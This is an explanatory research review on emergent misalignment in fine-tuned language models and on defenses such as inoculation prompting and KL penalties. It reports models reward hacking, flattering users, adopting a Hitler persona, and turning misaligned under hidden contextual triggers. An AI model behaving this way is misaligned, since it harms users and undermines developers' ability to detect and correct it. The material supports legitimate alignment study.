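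The judge's instructions also affect what counts as spread. Mukherjee and colleagues had the same 547,156 answers scored in two ways. The judge classified 25.4% as unsafe under their own instructions, which ask whether advice in a given field is dangerous, but only 4.3% as misaligned under the standard rules for alignment and coherence. Their lines had similar slopes under both methods, so the relation between domains holds under either. But most of the behavior behind their main results is poor safety advice, which is much closer to the training data than wanting to enslave humanity.

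Domingues and colleagues also measured how much information is lost by using a single misalignment rate. The rate on the eight usual questions left unexplained 40.5% of the variation in the eight behaviors they measured separately. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

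A hierarchical model with only one general trait would not easily explain this, because it predicts that all eight behaviors rise and fall together. A model with separate traits for dishonesty, cruelty and prejudice could explain the differences. But if researchers add a trait whenever two behaviors don't change together, the model can fit any pattern. To be testable, it would have to predict from the examples alone which behaviors will increase.

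The differences between models are just as large. The overall shift, averaged over 13 datasets, was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which learned its training data but hardly changed elsewhere. A Bayesian could say that Qwen3.8 has a strong prior that faults are narrow. Domingues and colleagues suggest a more mechanical cause, because the model has an unusual design and LoRA adjusted its attention, the part that combines information from different words, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Full fine-tuning on the same data would help separate these explanations, since a prior about character should still limit the spread when every layer can change.

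## Why does training favor a broad fault over a narrow one?

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice about equally well by adopting a character that is bad in general or one that is only a bad doctor, so the breadth of the fault depends on the model's prior. Neural networks have something like a prior because training reaches some solutions more easily than others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, note that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. To find out why training favors the broad solution, they forced a model to learn the narrow one and compared the two.

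### Forcing a model to learn the narrow fault

The team first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice in the ordinary way. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Next, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other subjects. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If P and Q are two models' probabilities for the next word, it is

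sum over all words of P(word) × log [P(word) / Q(word)]

This is 0 when the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Training then minimized

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o turned the medical examples into parallel ones in fields such as finance, each with a good and a bad answer. The model had to keep giving both kinds of answer roughly the probabilities it gave them before fine-tuning.

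With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent a narrow fault, although ordinary training doesn't produce one.

Models trained with weaker penalties only looked narrow. When the team scaled up the learned weight changes, the models became broadly misaligned, so they had learned the broad fault at low strength. The comparison below uses models that stayed narrow after this scaling.

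### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's activations. The others were a small LoRA adapter (rank 1) and a larger one (rank 32). All three acted on one layer in the middle of the network.

Efficiency here means reaching a low loss with a small change to the model. The team scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data at each size. Even on this narrow task, the broad solution always reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow one, and it typically did so at a smaller size.

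To test stability, they added noise. If x is the learned change and y is random noise perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

When y is as long as x, this rotates the change without altering its size. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original change remains. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms.

The team then removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training them on the medical data, and the models became broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behavior elsewhere.

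The comparison is somewhat biased against the narrow solution, because the penalty used to train it can raise the medical loss by ruling out useful changes that happen to affect other subjects. A narrow model trained another way might be more efficient. This narrow solution was unstable once the penalty was removed, but that doesn't rule out a better one. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how models generalize.

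### How much bad data it takes

Broad misalignment appeared in GPT-4o when about a quarter of the health advice it was trained on was bad, and in Soligo and colleagues' model when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of a mixture with good advice on other subjects. Eliminating it took about twelve good examples for every bad one, but at that ratio the model had barely learned the narrow fault either, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

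A Bayesian learner would have done better with the same data. In the three-hypothesis example, each good answer in another domain favors the narrow fault by 9.9 to 1, so five good answers for every bad one should quickly rule out a broad fault.

Other teams have kept the fault narrow with much less good data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and got misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions. Adding 5% harmless examples, chosen at random, lowered this to 4.42%. Specially selected harmless examples, also at 5%, lowered it to 1.48%, while the rate of bad medical answers stayed at about 52%.

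Their selection method favored examples that are much more probable under an aligned model than under misaligned ones. These examples are strong Bayesian evidence against a bad persona, so it makes sense that they worked better than random ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the method also worked on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice. The harmless examples covered a wide range of everyday requests, which may explain why they helped more than Soligo and colleagues' good advice did.

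The number of distinct bad examples also affects how broad the fault becomes. When Soligo and colleagues trained the small adapter repeatedly on about 4 examples, or the large one on 15 to 25, the fault often stayed narrow. With 5 examples, the small adapter sometimes became broadly misaligned. The models that stayed narrow gave bad medical advice much less often than those trained with the penalty, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

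A model may memorize the answers when there are only a few examples and adopt a bad persona when there are more. Memorizing takes more capacity with every example, while adopting the persona takes about the same amount regardless, so the persona eventually requires less. A larger adapter has more room to memorize and should switch later, as it did. An inference about character would not produce this pattern, because two or three bad acts were already enough to bring the broad fault close to its maximum probability.

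*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar threshold for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Training on a random 1% of the examples (59) caused little misalignment, while training on 5% (295) caused about as much as the whole set, which produced a misalignment rate of around 45%. But fewer examples also meant fewer training steps. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of steps constant, the 59 they had estimated to be most influential restored most of the misalignment, while the 59 they had estimated to be least influential caused barely any.

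The choice of examples therefore matters as well as their number. Harmfulness ratings from a separate classifier only partly predicted which examples were influential, and the most influential ones differed between models. Some of the effect also came from how well the model learned its task. Training on only the least influential fifth of the data reduced bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

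### Why a narrow fault might be harder to learn

A narrow fault is a broad fault with a condition added. "Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical", and representing the condition may require a larger or more delicate change to the network.

Results from reinforcement learning support the idea that the broad rule is easy to specify. Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning supplies only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a written reply, yet it still caused broad misalignment. This result also weakens the explanation that fine-tuning on bad advice might simply teach the instruction used to generate it. Researchers usually generate bad advice by instructing a model to give wrong answers, but reinforcement learning doesn't give the model any such answers to copy.

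A narrow fault can also have a higher loss when it is unclear whether its condition is met. Suppose a character with a broad fault gives bad advice with probability 0.9 on any subject. One with a narrow fault does so with probability 0.9 when it takes a question to be medical and 0.01 otherwise. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If the narrow character is 95% sure that it is medical, the probability of bad advice is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.856. A bad answer to this question in the dataset favors the broad fault by 0.9 / 0.856, or about 1.05 to 1. The table shows how this ratio compounds over independent examples, starting from even odds.

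| Confidence that each question is medical | Odds on the broad fault after 100 examples | After 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 99% | 2.7 to 1 | about 10²⁶ to 1 |
| 95% | 160 to 1 | about 10¹³² to 1 |

Even slight doubt could therefore favor the broad fault, which would explain why the broad solution had a lower loss on purely medical data. But a model could avoid nearly all of the added loss with a slightly looser condition, such as "if the question is about the body", which would cover questions about jaw pain and still exclude those about dinner with dictators. So the argument better explains why a fault might spread to related subjects than why it spreads to everything.

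Pre-training text may also contain few characters who are bad in only one field. A model would then already have a representation of a villain, but would have to learn one of a terrible doctor who is otherwise kind. Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution changed the model's predictions on pre-training text more than a narrow solution of the same size did. However, they describe this measure as still ill-defined, and they ran no pre-training experiments, so the link to the characters in the text is a guess.

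### When the data pay for a condition

If a narrow fault is harder to learn because the model must also learn when to show it, models should learn that condition when it helps them fit their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the set, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. A model that poisoned every dish would fit most of this data badly.

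The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. It did so in 8.7% of answers to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of answers to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Neither user had asked for a recipe. The model had learned from the harmless recipes when to behave badly, but its bad behavior wasn't limited to recipes.

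Insecure code gave a similar result. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when they used a system prompt to request answers in a code template, the same model's rate was 25%. Some of the apparent success of mixing in good data, including Kaczér and colleagues' result, may therefore come from testing models only when the condition that triggers misalignment is absent.

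### How a complexity penalty acts as a prior

The cost of a condition can be written as a prior probability. Suppose that describing a hypothesis takes L bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. Giving it a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ makes every extra bit halve its probability. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule then gives, up to a constant,

−log₂ P(hypothesis | data) = L − log₂ P(data | hypothesis)

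The last term, with its minus sign, is the number of bits needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known. The most probable hypothesis therefore gives the shortest total description, a principle known as minimum description length.

If it takes 10 bits to specify "only if medical", a broad fault starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as a narrow one. More examples of bad medical advice don't reduce that ratio. Each good answer in another domain divides it by about 9.9, so four of them make the narrow fault more probable.

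Common ways of favoring simple networks work similarly, although neural networks have no explicit list of hypotheses. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can be derived from a prior on the weights, such as a bell curve centered on zero. Under this prior, a solution that needs smaller weights has a higher prior probability, which corresponds to what Soligo and colleagues call efficiency.

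Stability corresponds to another part of the description, the precision of the weights. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), weights in a sharp minimum, where small changes greatly increase the loss, have to be stated very precisely, while a rough description is enough in a flat minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a formula that combines the two ideas. A region of similar networks has a shorter description if it is larger or closer to the center of the prior. If we apply the formula to the change made by fine-tuning, the broad solution's efficiency and stability both shorten its description.

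A small difference in noise tolerance can create an extreme prior in favor of the broad solution. Suppose the broad steering vector tolerates just 1% more noise than the narrow one in each of its 5,120 dimensions. Its region is then larger by a factor of 1.01⁵¹²⁰, or about 10²². If training picked solutions in proportion to the size of their regions, it would almost never find the narrow one.

It is uncertain how closely real training follows such a prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) treats networks' bias toward simple functions as a Bayesian prior that carries over to the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of this idea, in which training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Soligo and colleagues' mixed dataset suggests the same. If each good answer in another domain favored the narrow fault by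 9.9 to 1, 23 such answers would overcome prior odds of 10²² to 1 in favor of the broad fault. If broad misalignment persists despite far more good answers than that, a prior for simplicity cannot be the whole explanation.

### Is the preference rational?

Any set of description lengths defines a coherent prior, but that prior may be inaccurate. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that a hypothesis's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A broad fault has a shorter description than a fault limited to medicine if the language has a word for "villain" but none for "quack", and the reverse is true if it has only "quack". Changing the language therefore changes the prior, but not how many villains and quacks there are in the world.

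Simplicity has a good reputation in machine learning partly because theorems in statistical learning theory show that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will probably perform about as well on new cases as on its training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, and they know of no comparable theorem for that kind of simplicity.

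Even the older theorems would not justify a broad conclusion here, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. They could support the prediction that a model trained on bad medical advice will answer new medical questions badly, but they imply nothing about its answers on politics.

A better defense of the preference is that how simply a network represents a character may be evidence of how common that character is. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, ideally −log₂ p bits for something with frequency p. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, so it could lead the model to represent common characters more simply than rare ones. If villains outnumber people with a single isolated fault in that text, a learner whose task is to continue the text would be rational to prefer a broad fault.

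The same preference could be wrong about real people, whose everyday honesty varies a lot between situations. It would also be wrong about AI assistants if they are unlike the characters in the text. And the size of the preference need not reflect how often a bad doctor is also a bad person. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no count of human characters could justify odds of 10²² to 1. Odds that large would come instead from the number of dimensions in the steering vector.

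## How does context change what a bad example implies?

A learner that tends to explain bad examples by broad faults can be misled by that tendency only if the examples look like evidence of a fault. Sometimes something else in the conversation explains the behavior. For example, a programmer who writes insecure code for a security class has done nothing wrong, so a learner that knows about the class should conclude almost nothing about the programmer's character.

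### How a request explains away a bad act

Suppose a bad character puts a security hole in 90% of its programs when nobody asks for one, and a good character does so in 1%. If the user asks for a hole, perhaps to test a scanner, the bad character supplies it 99% of the time and the good one 95%. The likelihood ratio of bad to good is then 90 without a request and 1.04 with one. Suppose also that the learner initially assigns a 1% probability to a character being bad and a 5% probability to a user asking for a hole.

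| What the learner knows | Probability of a bad character |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| The code has a hole | 14% |
| The code has a hole and nobody asked for it | 48% |
| The code has a hole and the user asked for it | 1.04% |

Seeing the hole raises the probability of both explanations, from 5% to 73% for a request and from 1% to 14% for a bad character. If the learner then finds the request, the probability of a bad character falls almost back to 1%, an effect called explaining away.

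A request excuses bad behavior only to the extent that a good character would also comply. If good characters comply with a request for ransomware 2% of the time and bad ones 95% of the time, complying still gives a likelihood ratio of almost 48 in favor of a bad character. Small ratios also compound. A ratio of about 1.04 is negligible for one program, but a hundred independent programs would multiply the odds by about 62 and raise the probability of a bad character from 1% to 38%. Over thousands of examples, the evidence stays weak only if good characters are almost as likely to comply as bad ones.

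### The same code as teaching material

Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment in which users requested insecure code for various legitimate reasons. Training on these examples did not make models broadly misaligned, which the researchers attribute to the users' reasons explaining the code without implying malice.

Later tests complicate this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. If the request had fully explained the behavior, the models should have learned to write insecure code only when someone asked for it. The request seems to have kept the bad behavior from spreading beyond code without stopping the models from writing insecure code.

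The teaching context may not have entirely prevented broad misalignment either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a class and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The rate was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so the original control holds up better in the model that Betley and colleagues first used. One of GPT-4.1's answers demeaned women, which preparing a class doesn't justify, even though it can justify writing insecure code.

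### Inoculation prompting

With inoculation prompting, developers supply the explanation themselves during training, then leave it out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits, but when the training examples included the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. In a small Qwen model, inoculating against capitals produced ordinary lowercase Spanish in at least 96% of replies. Inoculating against Spanish produced capitalized English in 35% or 75% of replies, depending on the test prompt. The training data contained no lowercase Spanish or capitalized English answers.

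The team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit the way they are graded, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three, but the models kept the narrow behavior. Tan and colleagues suggest that models perceive malicious intent in the data and that the instruction explains it away.

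Unlike a security class, an order to be evil does not make insecure code innocent, and a good assistant might refuse to follow it. But a learner could conclude that the Assistant acts maliciously when told to, rather than that it is malicious.

The meaning of the instruction matters, as it must if this account is right. For insecure code, a prompt describing an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors also worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers. With an ordinary prompt during this second stage, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but with "You are Alice" it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the team skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" no longer kept Bob speaking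 Spanish, so the prompt worked only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German.

One result from Tan and colleagues fits badly with explaining away. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. Afterward, it named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, but so did one about hating owls, which can't explain a love of them. A prompt about loving birds didn't prevent it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl", in which case any training prompt containing the word could make that change unnecessary.

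### Why stronger prompts work better

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it on four kinds of unwanted behavior. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the visible test case by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had apparently learned about Python and following instructions from the bad solutions without picking up as much of the cheating.

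The team also measured how strongly each prompt produced the unwanted behavior before training, and correlated this with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Writing toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Hard-coding answers to pass a test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
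| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in math | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |

The rule failed for the Qwen model that learned to hard-code answers. Some prompts worked even though none of them had made the model cheat before training. On Mixtral, an example of cheating placed in the prompt also worked well, though it hadn't made the model cheat before training either.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formal account of why the rule usually holds. They start from training that maximizes a reward while penalizing changes to the model, and treat the reward as a combination of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness or flattery. The best solution is then

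log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σᵢ (1/β) log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ and π* are the probabilities of reply y to prompt x before and after training, cᵢ is the score for concept i, β is the strength of the penalty, and K(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Now let u be an unwanted concept and P a prompt that asks for it. If P makes replies that express u more probable, then

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log cᵤ(x, y)

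where λ is how strongly the prompt elicits the concept. If training aims at the same replies with or without P, the part of the signal left for the model to learn about u is

(1/β − λ) log cᵤ(x, y)

The prompt has already supplied the rest, so a stronger prompt leaves the model less to learn. When λ exceeds 1/β, training pushes the model away from the concept.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time and 90% of the training examples show misbehavior. Training with a prompt moves the prompted model's rate of misbehavior the rest of the way to 90%. If training multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same factor with and without the prompt, the results are as follows.

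| Misbehavior with the prompt, before training | Misbehavior without it, after training |
|---|---|
| 1% (the prompt has no effect) | 90% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the prompted model starts out worse than the data, so training improves it. In an online discussion titled *Inoculation prompting*, one of Wichers's collaborators describes the method as making the prompted model "behave worse than the training data". On this view, the instruction only has to make the model likely to produce the behavior, and doesn't have to excuse it.

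Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting five traits, including overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness, in 5% of the training prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits, as did adding the trait directly to the model's internal activity during training or subtracting a score for it from the reward. Their derivation assumes that the concepts are independent, which may be false for closely related traits such as dishonesty and malice.

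### When the fault comes back

The table is also accurate only if everything a model learns with the prompt carries over when the prompt is removed. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a trait learned under a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can become tied to that prompt and appear less often without it. Part of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come from the change of prompt, and the same effect can suppress traits that the developer wants. This effect is unlikely to explain all of inoculation's success, since irrelevant prompts worked much less well in both of the 2025 papers.

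If a model has learned to associate a bad behavior with a prompt, similar prompts may also trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

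They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model identified as Hitler 31% of the time when given a particular formatting request. After inoculation, it almost never did, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% across training runs. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back. A model that understood why the original instruction excused the behavior would not treat an instruction forbidding it as another excuse.

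A model's internal activity predicts which prompts will trigger misalignment better than the prompts' wording does. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated versions of two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice. The smaller one gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the original inoculation prompt. Across many test prompts, that model's misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely its activity resembled its activity during training, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' text. In the larger model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. This is only a correlation, but it could explain why a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt also triggers misalignment.

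An invented word does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new marker word and used it in the inoculation prompts, but a test prompt that mentioned quarantine raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned behavior.

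Training a model on its own bad answers, rather than another model's, can reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, which either GPT-4.1 or a Qwen model had written under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, the misalignment rate was about 12% after training on GPT-4.1's own answers and 22% after training on Qwen's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, but training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen. Including the reasoning that led to each answer also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

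### What inoculation needs to know in advance

A developer has to know about a behavior before asking for it. Wichers and colleagues got their best results from quite specific instructions, and small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Mallen observes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own behavior during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment from Anthropic's production training.

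Prompts can't elicit some behaviors because the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the main task, then discard the first. In three tests, including ones on hate speech and a new cipher, prompts could not produce the unwanted behavior. The adapters suppressed it in these tests, while inoculation prompts mostly failed to.

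The simplest version of the adapter also left fewer surprising triggers than a prompt did. This version contains no request and doesn't describe the situation, so the result supports the view that inoculation works by making the behavior expected. However, the uncertainty across all nine tests was too large to say how much better the adapters were, and the simplest version lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

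Another remedy is to show the model what it should do when nobody asks for bad behavior. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a clean 5% of the training examples and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. They repeated this set to make up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. In all six tests, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than models given standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait.

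Mistakenly leaving bad behavior in the clean set made the trait spread, while mistakenly inoculating a good example did little harm. Bayes' rule predicts this difference. In the earlier example, an unrequested security hole multiplies the odds of a bad character by 90, but a secure program written despite a request for a hole can only lower those odds.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A training prompt can also limit how far a behavior spreads without requesting that behavior. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads, while training in a distant context mainly changes a local one.

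In a preliminary experiment, Qwen3-4B accepted every harmful request after being trained to do so without a system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt. The training had weakened the instruction's effect but not eliminated it.

For the main test, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Each behavior had 15 training prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an angel and an amnesiac. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. The team measured how narrow each behavior was as

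narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

leaving out test prompts that asked for the behavior. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. For brevity, they used the relative reduction in length instead.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues also ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt and averaged the model's internal activity. They then measured how far this average was from the average without an added prompt. Prompts with a greater distance tended to produce narrower behavior, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They caution that distance predicts which contexts will produce narrower behavior, but not how far a given behavior will spread.

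They looked for the two levels inside the models by replacing parts of a trained model's activity with the original model's. Replacing the activity at the system prompt removed more of a behavior that had stayed narrow, while replacing it at the marker that opens the assistant's reply had more effect on a behavior that had spread. That marker is the same in every conversation, so it is a plausible place for a shared persona to influence behavior.

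#### Moving a context closer to the default

To test whether a prompt's distance from the default causes narrowness, the team trained Qwen to respond to web texts as it would by default while under a prompt describing a playful mentor. This reduced the prompt's distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the unwanted behaviors under that prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero, and that of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6. The narrowness of goblins fell less, from 61.9 to 51.3.

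Some of the change in sycophancy may have come from the extra training alone. When the team instead trained an unrelated persona to imitate another, the result for the mentor prompt hardly changed, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9. The narrowness of reward hacking rose to 26.0 in the same control, so its fall to zero in the main experiment is better evidence for their theory than the change in sycophancy.

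#### Shared and local levels

These results fit the earlier hierarchical model if τ² is the variance of the shared persona and σ² is the variance of departures from it in a particular context. After many bad acts in one context, a learner should attribute τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the bad behavior to the shared persona. If τ² is 1, that share is 80% in a context close to the default, with σ² = 0.25, and 10% in an unusual context, with σ² = 9. The learner should attribute most of the bad behavior to the unusual context because large departures from the persona are less surprising there. The instruction to be malicious and evil may work partly for this reason.

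This is an interpretation of the results, since the team did not estimate either variance. Similarity alone could also produce the correlation. A prompt far from the default may also be far from most of the test prompts, in which case a behavior trained on that prompt would spread less even without a shared persona. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing training prompts that are equally far from the test prompts but at different distances from the default.

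#### Protecting the shared persona

If the shared persona spreads the behavior, protecting it should keep the behavior local. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty for changing the model's replies under the default prompt:

loss on the task under the training prompt + KL divergence from the original model under the default prompt

Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep training from changing behavior on other subjects, while this one is meant to keep it from changing behavior under other prompts. Without the penalty, Qwen reward hacked about as often under other prompts (69.5%) as under the training prompt (69.0%). With it, the rates were 10.7% under other prompts and 74.2% under the training prompt. For Llama, the penalty reduced the rate under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%, which is still considerable.

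The penalty also mostly confined emergent misalignment to the training prompt. The team trained Llama on risky financial advice with a meaningless session number in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the session number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts, so the arbitrary prompt did little by itself to contain the misalignment. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%.

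The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that supplied its own passing test. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 42–55% of answers under four test prompts. A version of the penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. With the penalty, accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. Hacking rates were still 23–45% with inoculation prompting, although the inoculation prompt in this test described the loophole to the model.

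The penalty prevented hacking even under the training prompt, so it did not work here by limiting learned hacking to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model try the exploit too rarely for training to reward it. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also eliminated hacking, but accuracy rose only to 40.7%. Each method had three training runs, and the accuracy ranges overlapped, so it is still uncertain whether protecting the default persona works better.

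## What prior about its own character should an assistant have?

A KL penalty is an external limit on how much training changes a model. A model with a suitable prior about its own character would need less of this restraint because it would generalize less broadly from bad examples. To choose that prior, we need a standard for when broad generalization is a mistake, and that standard is different for an assistant than for a predictor of human text.

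### Forecasting a character and acting as one

A model that predicts human text should have priors that match the people who write it. Under the cautious priors in the three-hypothesis example, someone who keeps producing insecure code has about a 9% chance of behaving badly in an unrelated domain. If that figure holds for human writers, a model continuing such a person's documents is right to depict bad behavior in unrelated domains about 9% of the time.

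The same figure would be disastrous in an assistant that chose its replies by sampling from the forecast, because about one reply in eleven would be bad. People who act on uncertain beliefs don't usually vary their actions in proportion to those beliefs. A doctor who is 91% sure which of two drugs suits a certain kind of patient will prescribe that drug to every such patient.

Human writers may also be the wrong population on which to base the prior, because developers choose an assistant's training data and hardly ever want an assistant that is malicious everywhere. A dataset full of bad replies is more likely to come from poor filtering, cheap data or a safety experiment. So a broad character flaw should probably have a lower prior in an assistant than in a stranger whose code has the same vulnerabilities.

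### Is there a fact to get right?

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a dispute between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper on the persona selection model. The essay quotes Chalmers as arguing that Claude "realizes the assistant" and does not role-play it. Lindsey asked whether a model that continues an interview with John F. Kennedy also realizes Kennedy. He thought it was an open empirical question whether post-training sets the Assistant apart from other characters.

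The essay argues that the character of an AI assistant fits what a model encounters better than the character of Kennedy does. A model that thinks it is Kennedy can't phone his wife or sign a check, and it knows far too many programming languages, whereas a model that thinks it is an AI assistant finds users, Python interpreters and memory files where it expects them. The essay predicts, without reporting an experiment, that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it heavily on coding tasks, it would be hard to get a system that saw itself as a president in the 1960s.

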